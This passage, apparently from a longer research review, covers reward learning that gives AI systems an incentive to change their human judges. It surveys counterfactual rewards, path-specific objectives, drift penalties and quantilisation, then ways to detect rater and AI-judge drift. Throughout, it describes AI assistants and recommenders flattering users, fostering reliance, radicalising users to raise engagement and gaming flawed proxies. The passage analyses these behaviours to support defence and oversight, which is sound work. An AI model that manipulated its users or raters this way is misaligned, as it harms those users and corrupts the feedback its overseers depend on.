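| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
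| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The second row is the most relevant to human feedback. Until the ordinary learner asks a parent, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, under which taking the money is worth 4.9. Asking would change the goal to the doctor's, which is worth less than 1. So the learner never asks, even though it has enough information to predict the answer.

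These scores favour the counterfactual learner by design, because the mother's answer is both its baseline and the standard used for scoring. If the father were the better judge, the ordinary learner would score its full 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual learner would do worse. The method keeps a system from influencing the standard, but someone still has to choose a good standard.

For a chat assistant, a suitable standard might be how users would have judged its replies if they had never used it. No reply could make that standard more lenient. But people who already liked flattery would have gone on liking it, so the assistant could still exploit that weakness. It could also still change people whenever the standard favoured doing so, and Derek's assistant, for example, would still push him into poetry.

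According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process unriggable, developers would have to settle in advance what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They could not correct the reward after seeing what the system does with it, although the chance to do so is a main reason for keeping people involved in training. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

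### Leaving out reward that comes through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) protects more than the reward function. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be delicate in this sense. Developers don't have to decide which beliefs are best, because the aim is only to remove the system's incentive to influence those beliefs.

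An ordinary objective credits an action a with all its effects. A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through Z. It scores the action by

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after a default action ā. The action has its usual effects on everything else. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this amounts to deleting every arrow that leads from the action into Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective has no incentive to control Z, and they treat the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues as a special case.

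Suppose an assistant sends a user two replies. The user would give the first reply 7 points if it were plain and 6 if it were flattering. But flattery would make the user more generous, so the second reply would earn 9 points instead of 7.

| First reply | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 + 9 = 15 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Plain | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

When the plain reply is the default action, the path-specific objective scores the second reply using the user's original level of generosity, so flattery no longer wins. But if the user had given the flattering reply 8 points straight away, flattery would still win by 15 to 14 under this objective. The method removes credit for changing the judge but does not correct the judge's existing errors.

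Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person blocks it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes them in and collects the 10 points. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot has to score its plans as if the person were still on the path. It then takes the long path, because pushing the person gains nothing.

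But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage in many cases, because the system can respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. The flexibility is less attractive when the change is in someone's judgement, because a system that accidentally made a user easier to please could then exploit that change.

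The system doesn't count the later gains from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, so it doesn't try to convert him. But each new decision starts from his actual state. If Bob already believes the theories when he signs up, the system keeps showing them to him, just as one that considers only the present step would. Its objective doesn't reward keeping him that way, but the result for Bob is the same as if it did.

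The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but withstands fumbling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. They also describe how this could fail if the content that interests a user most happens to radicalise them. One bad example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

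They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selecting the most successful recommenders had sped up changes in users' interests. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. Each time they selected recommenders, they scored them as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule of gradual change.

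Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. The drift didn't stop, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster by showing the same topics more often.

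Farquhar and colleagues also tried a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step. At first this seemed to reduce drift, mainly because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

To use a path-specific objective on real people, developers would need a causal diagram, some way to observe the delicate state, and a prediction of how that state would develop after the default action. They can't get that prediction from ordinary experiments when effects extend over several steps. A trial can compare users who receive flattering replies with users who don't, but no user can receive flattery while their standards develop as if they hadn't. Developers must either simulate this combination or make further causal assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which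 Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Penalising the changes that a model predicts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) leave in place a recommender's incentive to change people and try to outweigh it with a three-step method.

1. From records of what users saw and picked, train a network to estimate each user's current preferences.
2. Simulate a new recommender before any real user meets it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender shows a list, the simulated user picks an item, and the process repeats with that choice added to the history.
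3. Penalise the recommender if people's preferences end up far from where they would have been under changes that the developers consider safe.

Nobody observes preferences directly, so the first step must assume a link between preferences and choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x, and model the user's engagement with the item as their dot product, u·x. The chance that the user picks x is proportional to exp(β·u·x) times how common the item is in the list, where β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. Training adjusts the estimated preferences until they predict the recorded choices well.

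They propose two safe reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, their approximation of natural drift. The penalty is the amount by which engagement scored by the user's current preferences exceeds engagement scored by each reference point. For an item with scores r_now, r_initial and r_natural, the objective is

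r_now − λ₁(r_now − r_initial) − λ₂(r_now − r_natural).

When λ₁ and λ₂ are both one third, this equals a third of r_now + r_initial + r_natural, the sum Carroll and colleagues used to train their penalised recommenders. An item scores well only if it appeals to the user as they are now and would also have appealed to them without the system's influence.

How well this works depends on the weights. Bob would have kept his original outlook without the system, so for him both reference points are the same. Let ν be their combined weight relative to the weight on his current scores. Over H steps, converting him earns 100H − 200 − 100νH, and leaving him alone earns 10H + 10νH. With ν = 0.5, converting him is worthwhile over six steps or more, but once ν exceeds about 0.82, it is never worthwhile. Equal weights on all three scores give ν = 2, which is well above that threshold, but a system that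 could gain much more from the changed person would need a heavier penalty.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with true preferences only in simulation. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, and every user started near 130 degrees. They made choices more predictable in some other parts of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one region, and one that considered only the next choice pushed them less strongly.

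The table gives average totals for recommenders that trained on the users' true dynamics.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

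The long-term recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, but the same items would have scored about zero under its users' initial preferences and below zero under their natural preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this 30% fall as slight, though many companies would disagree.

The summed score, which adds up engagement as scored by current, initial and natural preferences, rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender trained on those same three terms, so the large rise mostly shows that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether those preferences are good reference points, which the experiment can't establish.

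A company wouldn't know its users' true dynamics, so the team also trained recommenders entirely against the learned model. Under the true dynamics, the penalised recommender had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the learned model was good enough to train with, at least in this setting.

It was less reliable as a warning system. It ranked the two recommenders correctly and estimated the penalised one's sum at 15.15, close to the truth. But it was far too optimistic about the unpenalised one, which changed people more, and put its sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure. This may be because a recommender with a strong influence takes people into states that were rare in the old data. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would help the model to generalise.

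With real users, developers could check the model's predictions of choices but not its estimates of preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that a somewhat wrong assumption about how people choose did little harm in their tests, and that poor predictions of choices were a useful sign of such an error. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance as people form new beliefs about the world, and capturing these changes may take much more data.

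The penalty also applies to good changes that the developers didn't list as safe. Someone who discovers jazz through their feed and comes to love it has moved away from both reference points. If developers relied only on initial preferences and weighted them heavily, the penalty would encourage lock-in.

### Optimising less

Quantilisation requires no model of the person. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Developers start with a base distribution of actions that are acceptable on average, such as those a person would likely take. They rank the actions by the proxy, keep the top fraction q, and choose at random from those. For example, a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

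A hypothetical assistant has four kinds of reply in its base distribution. The manipulative ones do 50 points of harm that the ratings don't reflect.

| Kind of reply | Share of base replies | Rating | Unrated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 5 | 0 |
| Good | 30% | 7 | 0 |
| Excellent | 9% | 8 | 0 |
| Manipulative | 1% | 10 | 50 |

A system that maximises ratings sends a manipulative reply every time. A quantiliser's results depend on q.

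| q | Manipulative replies | Average rating | Average harm | Rating minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base distribution) | 1% | 5.92 | 0.5 | 5.42 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 7.30 | 1.25 | 6.05 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.20 | 5 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Mild selection improves on the base distribution because it removes ordinary replies while manipulation is still rare. Stronger selection raises the ratings further but makes the true result worse, so a developer who could see only the ratings would not know where to stop.

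What the developer does have is a bound. Keeping the top fraction q and rescaling the probabilities can make any reply at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If D is the base distribution, Q the quantiliser's and c(y) ≥ 0 the harm from reply y, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(y)·c(y) = E_D[c] / q.

So a 0.1-quantiliser causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, whatever the harm and whichever replies cause it. In the example, the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The quantiliser reaches this bound because the most harmful replies have the highest ratings. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score.

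Ordinary RLHF has no fixed cap of this kind. In an earlier example, corrections scored 1 and agreeing replies scored 0, except for one agreeing reply in a hundred, which scored 3. Those rare replies made up 0.3% of the starting policy's output, and training at β = 3 raises their share about 210-fold, to about 63%. A 0.1-quantiliser couldn't raise it above 3%, and all its other replies would be corrections. Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely, because a reply must appear in the sample to be chosen. Choosing the best of ten replies therefore has the same bound on harm as a 0.1-quantiliser.

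The bound does little to limit faults that are already common. If a starting policy endorses a false claim 30% of the time and raters prefer those endorsements, a 0.3-quantiliser will endorse it every time. This satisfies the bound, because the fault has become only about 3.3 times as common. Quantilisation protects against rare behaviour that scores very highly, but sycophancy is often common in the starting policy.

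The bound also weakens when decisions repeat. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses each reply separately can make a particular series of three replies 1,000 times as likely. In the invented example, the chance of three manipulative replies in a row rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and changing a person's standards usually takes many conversations. Ranking whole conversations instead of single replies would keep the factor at ten for the entire series, but would leave much less room to improve each reply.

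Finally, the bound covers only harm that the proxy misses, and a proxy can also miss benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the benefits and harms that the proxy misses can both be unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Human raters may give a low rating to an unwelcome warning that would prevent a disaster, and a quantiliser that keeps only the top half of replies would drop it. *When to use quantilization* therefore lists among its conditions that the system must not make large, unseen benefits rarer.

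Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Measured by true success, quantilisers outperformed full optimisation on all three tasks. However, a quantiliser clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results support optimising less but give little reason to prefer quantilisation to imitation.

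### What the four methods require

| Method | What developers must supply | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward learning | The standard people would have had under a baseline policy | Little freedom to correct the standard during use | The system exploits errors in that standard, or changes people because the standard favours it |
| Path-specific objective | A line between delicate and robust states, and a prediction of the delicate ones after a default action | All reward that depends on changing the person | Side effects change the person anyway |
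| Safe-shift penalty | A model of how preferences change, a list of safe changes, and weights | 30% of engagement in the simulation, plus good changes missing from the list | The gain from influence exceeds the penalty, or the model misses the influence |
| Quantilisation | A base distribution that is safe on average | Most of the benefit of unusually good actions | Common faults become more common, and small effects add up over many decisions |

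Of the four objectives, quantilisation is the easiest to apply to a chat assistant, because developers already have a starting policy to use as the base distribution and don't need to know how any user would have developed without the assistant. It is also the only one that limits exploitation of errors the judge already had. However, it restricts harmless improvements as much as harmful influence, and its protection is weakest against slow change.

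The other three methods target changes in the judge, and all of them depend on estimating what a person would have preferred if the system had acted differently. Researchers can calculate this counterfactual in simulations because they wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. A company could approximate it by keeping some users on a baseline version of the product, but this would show how the groups differ, not how a particular user would have changed. The safe-shift penalty tolerates errors best of the three, because it can still discourage the worst policies when its estimate of influence is rough, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

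A developer could also combine a path-specific objective with a cap on optimisation pressure. The objective would remove the credit for making users more generous, and the cap would limit how far the system exploits the generosity they already have.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its "No other objectives" section commits OpenAI to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI added the section in September 2025, less than five months after it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

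This commitment resembles the four methods more than a ban on particular replies would, because it limits what the developer may optimise for. It excludes revenue and time on site, two proxies that a system could raise by making people dependent on it. It does not cover thumbs-up ratings, so a developer could keep to the wording and still train on the approval of users whose standards the assistant had changed. Someone also has to decide which hours of use are beneficial, and users who have come to rely on an assistant may say that all of them are.

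In the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The same edition added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither users nor outside developers can override that section.

These rules specify how the model should behave but not what its training rewards. If fostering emotional reliance raises ratings, a reward based on those ratings will favour it even though the rules discourage it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. It also describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and tries to avoid tying it to particular training recipes. Outsiders therefore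 can't tell from the Spec whether OpenAI uses a counterfactual standard, a penalty for induced drift or anything similar.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude’s constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, while accepting that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. The company uses the document in training, though *Claude’s new constitution* warns that the model's outputs might not always live up to it. A model with good judgement might avoid fostering dependence in situations that no rule anticipated, but checking that it does so would be harder than checking whether a training objective includes a penalty.

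OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few example scenarios for each. Such tests can catch a reply that encourages someone to rely on the assistant, but they can't detect a change in the people who use it because they examine only the model.

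## Measuring whether the judge has changed

An assistant's ratings may rise because its replies have improved or because its users have become easier to please. Anchor items, which are the same items judged again later, can help separate the two explanations.

Write the average score at time t as Q_t + L_t, where Q is the quality of the items and L the leniency of the judges. An anchor item has the same quality both times, so apart from chance its score changes by L₂ − L₁. Subtracting this from the change in the scores of new items leaves the real improvement:

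(change for new items) − (change for anchor items) = Q₂ − Q₁.

If new replies score 1 point higher than last year's did, but last year's replies score 0.7 points higher when people rate them again, the replies have improved by 0.3 points. This assumes that the judges have become more lenient by the same amount towards old and new replies.

### An anchor item in a study of scientists

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used an anchor to check whether an AI system had become better at proposing research ideas. They asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, summarised a published paper close to the participant's field and was the same both times. All the ideas had the same format, and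 participants didn't know that one would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

The system generated a pool of 100 ideas for each participant. In the first wave, an AI evaluator picked the six AI ideas from this pool using weights the team had set by hand. The team then fitted the evaluator to first-wave ratings and had it pick again from the same pool. If the scientists' standards had stayed fixed, higher scores in the second wave would have meant the fitting had worked.

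| | Change in overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | +0.29 | – |
| Control idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| AI ideas minus control | −0.156 | −0.766 to 0.454 |

Without the control, the team could have reported an improvement of 0.29 points. The corrected result shows no sign of an improvement, but its interval runs from a loss of about three-quarters of a point to a gain of almost half a point, and the original 0.29 lies well inside it. The study therefore neither shows a gain nor rules one out. Zhang and colleagues go further than this result when they conclude that the gains were transient.

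Much of the uncertainty comes from the control, because each participant rated six AI ideas per wave but only one control, and people's ratings are inconsistent. The typical error in one rating was 1.585 points. Measuring a change involves two ratings, so one person's score for the same idea has to move by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before we can be confident their opinion has changed.

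With this much inconsistency, a true drift of 0.44 points would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, even after averaging over 63 people. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 200 people with one control each. More controls per person would also help, but the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, and the team worried about tiring people.

### Whether the scientists drifted at all

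The rise in the control's score was not significant either (p = 0.121). The rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points depending on how the team handled outliers, and was significant under some of those methods.

Two other results suggest less drift. A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both waves, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues used this group to check whether practice with the survey raises scores, but a general rise in leniency would have raised them too.

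The evaluator also happened to pick some of the same AI ideas twice, on average 2.78 of the six, and these were in effect extra anchors. Among the AI ideas that appeared in only one wave, the uncorrected gain was 0.57 points. These made up about 54% of the total, so they account for a rise of about 0.31 in the overall average, which is slightly more than the 0.29 observed. The repeated AI ideas must therefore have hardly changed. (This is a rough estimate, because the overlap varied between participants.)

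The control's score may have risen for reasons that didn't apply to the AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that participants rated it higher because it was familiar, or because they compared it with the AI ideas they had seen in the meantime. If either happened, subtracting the full 0.44 would hide some real improvement.

Despite the paper's title, its firmest finding is that scientists' judgement varies, not that it drifts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) interprets low agreement between a person's answers to the same question at different times as a sign that the person has no settled opinion. It measures this agreement separately from the effects of wording and the order of the two replies.

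### Choosing anchors that can reveal drift

In an earlier example, months of flattery led raters to give a flattering answer 9 points instead of 4, while a plain answer still got 7. If all the anchors were plain, they would show no drift. If half were flattering, the average would rise by 2.5 points, and separate averages for the two kinds would show where the rise came from. A useful anchor set therefore includes items with the qualities that developers suspect are winning raters over.

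People can also change their standards because of what they learn from the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers who graded a language model's outputs kept revising their criteria, which it calls criteria drift. It compares them to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after seeing students' common errors. Someone who has learned that assistants invent references might give an old reply a lower score than before. The anchor would correctly show that the judge had changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

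### Recalibrated scales and redefined concepts

Organisational researchers had this problem long before AI assistants existed. They often asked staff to rate their managers before and after a training course, and the course could change how staff used the rating scale. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change, which *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains with examples. The same distinction applies to a chat assistant.

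| Change | What changes | Example with a chat assistant | Effect on anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The thing people judge | The replies become more accurate | None |
| Beta | The scale people use | A reply that used to earn 6 now earns 7 | All scores move, though not always equally |
| Gamma | The concept people have in mind | "Helpful" used to mean accurate and now means warm | Warm replies rise, and accurate but blunt ones fall |

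Bedeian and colleagues propose correcting for beta change by asking people for two ratings each time, one of how things are and one of how they would like them to be. The ideal ratings don't describe actual conditions, so they can't show real change. For each person, their method fits a line that predicts later ideal ratings from earlier ones across several questions, then uses it to convert earlier actual ratings to the new scale. If every ideal rating has gone up by one point, an earlier actual rating of 3 becomes 4 on the new scale, so a later actual rating of 4 shows no improvement.

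The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for both ratings on a given day, and that their ideals stay the same. Someone who has come to want more praise from an assistant will give higher ideal ratings for praise, and the method could misclassify that increase as a change in how they use the scale.

Health researchers call such changes response shift. Patients who have lived with an illness may rate their quality of life by a new standard, which makes it hard to tell whether a treatment worked. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) divides response shift into recalibration (beta change), reconceptualisation (gamma change) and reprioritisation, a change in how much different things matter to a person. The Duke scientists showed no significant reprioritisation, because they gave each of the eight qualities about the same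 weight as before.

Sébille and colleagues examined 11 methods and concluded that none is best overall, because researchers using any of them can mistake something else for response shift. For instance, patients may report less acute pain but the same pain in general either because of response shift (they have got used to pain and started to rate it differently) or because they have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain.

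Two common assumptions would cause particular trouble with AI systems. Most of the methods assume the majority of people have shifted in the same direction, so they could miss a change in the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant learned to exploit. Structural equation models, which infer something like quality of life from answers to many questions, also assume only a minority of the questions are affected. If an assistant led its users to answer every question more generously, the model would count the change as a real improvement.

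### Asking people to look back

Health researchers often use the then-test, in which patients rate their present condition after treatment and then re-rate their condition before it. Suppose a patient rated her quality of life at 5 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but now rates the earlier period at 3. By her present standard she has improved by 3 points, not 1, and her scale has shifted by 2.

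This assumes that patients use the same standard for both later ratings and remember their earlier condition accurately. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, and found that neither held. The patients' standards of comparison differed more often between the two later ratings (83 cases) than between the original rating and the rating of their condition after treatment (70 cases). One woman rated her current quality of life at 3, comparing it with her life before cancer, but gave the period before treatment a 7, comparing it with her current life.

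In the then-test, patients look back and rate their earlier condition again. In 102 of 162 answers, they referred to a different period from the one they had originally rated, described their condition differently, or both. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues conclude that the test may replace one set of biases with another, but researchers still use it for lack of a better option. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, counts only shifts of at least 10 points out of 100 as meaningful, because no valid method separates a changed standard from a faulty memory.

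Developers can avoid part of this problem because a user can reread last month's reply before rating it again, whereas a patient has to rate last month's health from memory. The user may still remember the first rating, however, and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide drift.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, wanted to compare people who use the same scale differently. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest longevity, report the most illness in India, and Americans report even more. People in Bihar, which has poor medical facilities and low longevity, report very little, so the answers taken literally would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

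Their remedy is to have people rate both themselves and several imaginary people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. In a survey about political influence, for example, Alison and her neighbours lack clean water and are about to vote out their representative because of it. Moses also lacks clean water, but he can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two people rate Alison or Moses differently, they are using the scale differently. A simple correction replaces each person's self-rating with where it falls among their ratings of the vignettes.

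The same correction can work over time. Suppose a user rates an assistant at 7 and two fixed descriptions of other assistants at 5 and 8. A year later, the user rates the assistant at 8 and the same descriptions at 7 and 9. The assistant's rating has gone up, but it is still between the ratings of the two descriptions, so the increase is not clear evidence that the assistant has improved.

King and colleagues state two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale for themselves as they do for the imaginary people in the vignettes. It fails if, for instance, they apply a stricter standard to themselves when deciding who has "a lot of say" in government. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the level a vignette describes in the same way, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested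 both assumptions on adults aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries. Neither assumption held between countries, where age, sex and education drove the differences.

Following the same people over time avoids differences between countries, but a person's understanding of a description can still change. Someone who has come to think of warmth as help may read "an assistant that helps with problems" differently from how they read it a year ago. Descriptions of specific behaviour, such as pointing out an error in a user's budget, are less open to reinterpretation.

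### Watching for drift week by week

A company that serves people continuously could collect anchor ratings every week and look for drift as it develops. A standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control. Each week, one takes the average anchor score, subtracts its baseline value and divides by the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in that average. The result is z. The running total is then

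S = max(0, previous S + z − k).

S starts at zero. The allowance k keeps small chance variations from building up, and the lower limit of zero stops a run of low weeks from cancelling a later rise. The company investigates when S reaches a threshold h.

If k = 0.5 and h = 4, and the raters have become slightly more lenient so that z is exactly 1 every week, S grows by 0.5 each week and reaches 4 in week 8. No single week would stand out, because z is at least 1 by chance about one week in six.

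Real values of z also vary by chance. *XCHART Statement*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, lists the average time to an alarm for many values of k and h. The table below compares the figures for k = 0.5 and h = 4 with those for a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when a single week's z exceeds 2.75. That limit gives both rules the same rate of false alarms.

| Steady shift, in standard errors | Average weeks to an alarm, cumulative sum | Average weeks to an alarm, one week at a time |
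|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 335 | 335 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 161 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 82 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than the simpler rule does, but it is slightly slower to detect very large ones. Drift caused by months of use would probably be small at first.

This version detects only rising scores and gives one false alarm in 335 weeks, or about six years. Watching for falls as well reduces the interval to 168 weeks. A company that watched 50 groups of users separately for rising scores would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to one in 931 weeks per group, but increases the average delay in detecting a shift of 0.25 from 77 weeks to 142. A smaller allowance suits slow drift better. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the average delay for the same shift is 84 weeks,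 and false alarms come every 737 weeks.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose leniency grows by 0.05 standard errors a week. Ignoring chance variation, S stays at zero for ten weeks and reaches 4 in week 23. If the company instead compared each week with the week before, z would always be about 0.05, well below the allowance, and S would never rise, however far the raters drifted. The baseline must also be accurate. If it came from a single week whose ratings were one standard error too low, every later week would look too high, and a false alarm would come after about eight weeks.

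The more ratings the company collects, the smaller the drift it can detect. If its raters were as inconsistent as the Duke scientists, the standard error would be about 0.28 points with 63 ratings a week and 0.1 with 500.

### Comparing whole distributions

A cumulative sum of averages misses drift that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose anchor ratings used to be split equally among 4, 5 and 6, and are now split equally among 2, 5 and 8. The average is still 5, but some users have become much harsher and others much more generous.

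The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Bedeian and colleagues recommend for comparing ideal ratings, can detect this. For every possible score, it compares the share of ratings at or below that score in each period, and it uses the largest difference between the two shares. Here that difference is 0.33, because a third of the new ratings are at or below 2 and none of the old ones were. With about 100 ratings in each period, a difference of more than roughly 0.19 is significant at the 5% level.

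The test doesn't combine evidence across weeks, so it is a poor way to detect slow drift. Running it every week at the 5% level would also give about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

Comparing the average or distribution of scores ignores which item received which score. Suppose a user once gave a flattering reply 4 and a plain one 7, and now gives the flattering reply 7 and the plain one 4. The user's preference has reversed, but the average and distribution are the same. Detecting the reversal requires comparing scores item by item. Bedeian and colleagues calculate the correlation between a person's earlier and later ideal ratings for the same reason.

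### Checking an AI judge against people

Companies often use a language model to judge a system's outputs because people can't read them all. The judge can change overnight if its supplier updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to distinguish this from a change in the system being evaluated. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a fixed group of human-labelled items as anchors. At regular intervals, the judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A change in the system affects only the scores of new items, so if the anchors' scores shift too, the judge has changed.

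The method uses an e-process, a running measure of the evidence that the judge has changed. It starts at 1, and as long as the judge hasn't changed, its expected value never exceeds 1. The probability that it will ever reach 20 is then at most 5%, so the developer can set the alarm at 20 and check after every rating for years without exceeding that risk of a false alarm. The cumulative sum has no such limit and will eventually produce a false alarm.

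Because the human labels never change, the anchors show whether the AI judge still scores items as it did at the start, but not whether people would still give those items the same labels.

Netflix collects fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. The system generated hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week in a five-week test with tens of millions of members. When an explanation failed, the language model that wrote it had up to three more attempts to revise it, and the system dropped the explanation if it still failed.

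Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations as a pass or a fail, and the majority label counts as correct. Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each rater against the majority, using measures such as the share of bad explanations rejected. A judge score more than two standard deviations below the average rater's on any measure triggers an alert.

If three raters catch 86%, 90% and 94% of bad explanations, their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to catch at least 82%. If they catch 60%, 75% and 90%, the limit falls to 45%. Kong and colleagues chose this rule so that the judge would not be penalised for cases that people also find hard. But the limit would also fall if the raters' standards drifted apart.

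No alert occurred during the five weeks. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how the process would cope with changes over years.

The check also measures only whether people and the judge agree, so it can't detect a change they share. Suppose each rejects 20 of every 100 explanations, and 18 of those are the same, so the judge catches 90% of what people reject. A year later both have become more lenient and reject only 10 of every 100 explanations of the same quality, 9 of them the same. The judge still catches 90%, and the higher pass rate looks like better writing.

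Netflix's process can shift the raters' and the judge's standards together in several ways. Netflix adds each week's labels to the data for tuning the judge. When reviewers find a recurring problem, they revise the guidelines that raters and judges share, which "updates both sides of the comparison at once". These revisions are deliberate and may well be improvements, but they make later pass rates hard to compare with earlier ones. If the raters became more lenient and the judge did not, agreement might fall far enough to cause an alert. Netflix plans to respond to such alerts by retuning the judge on data that include the new labels, which would make the judge more lenient too.

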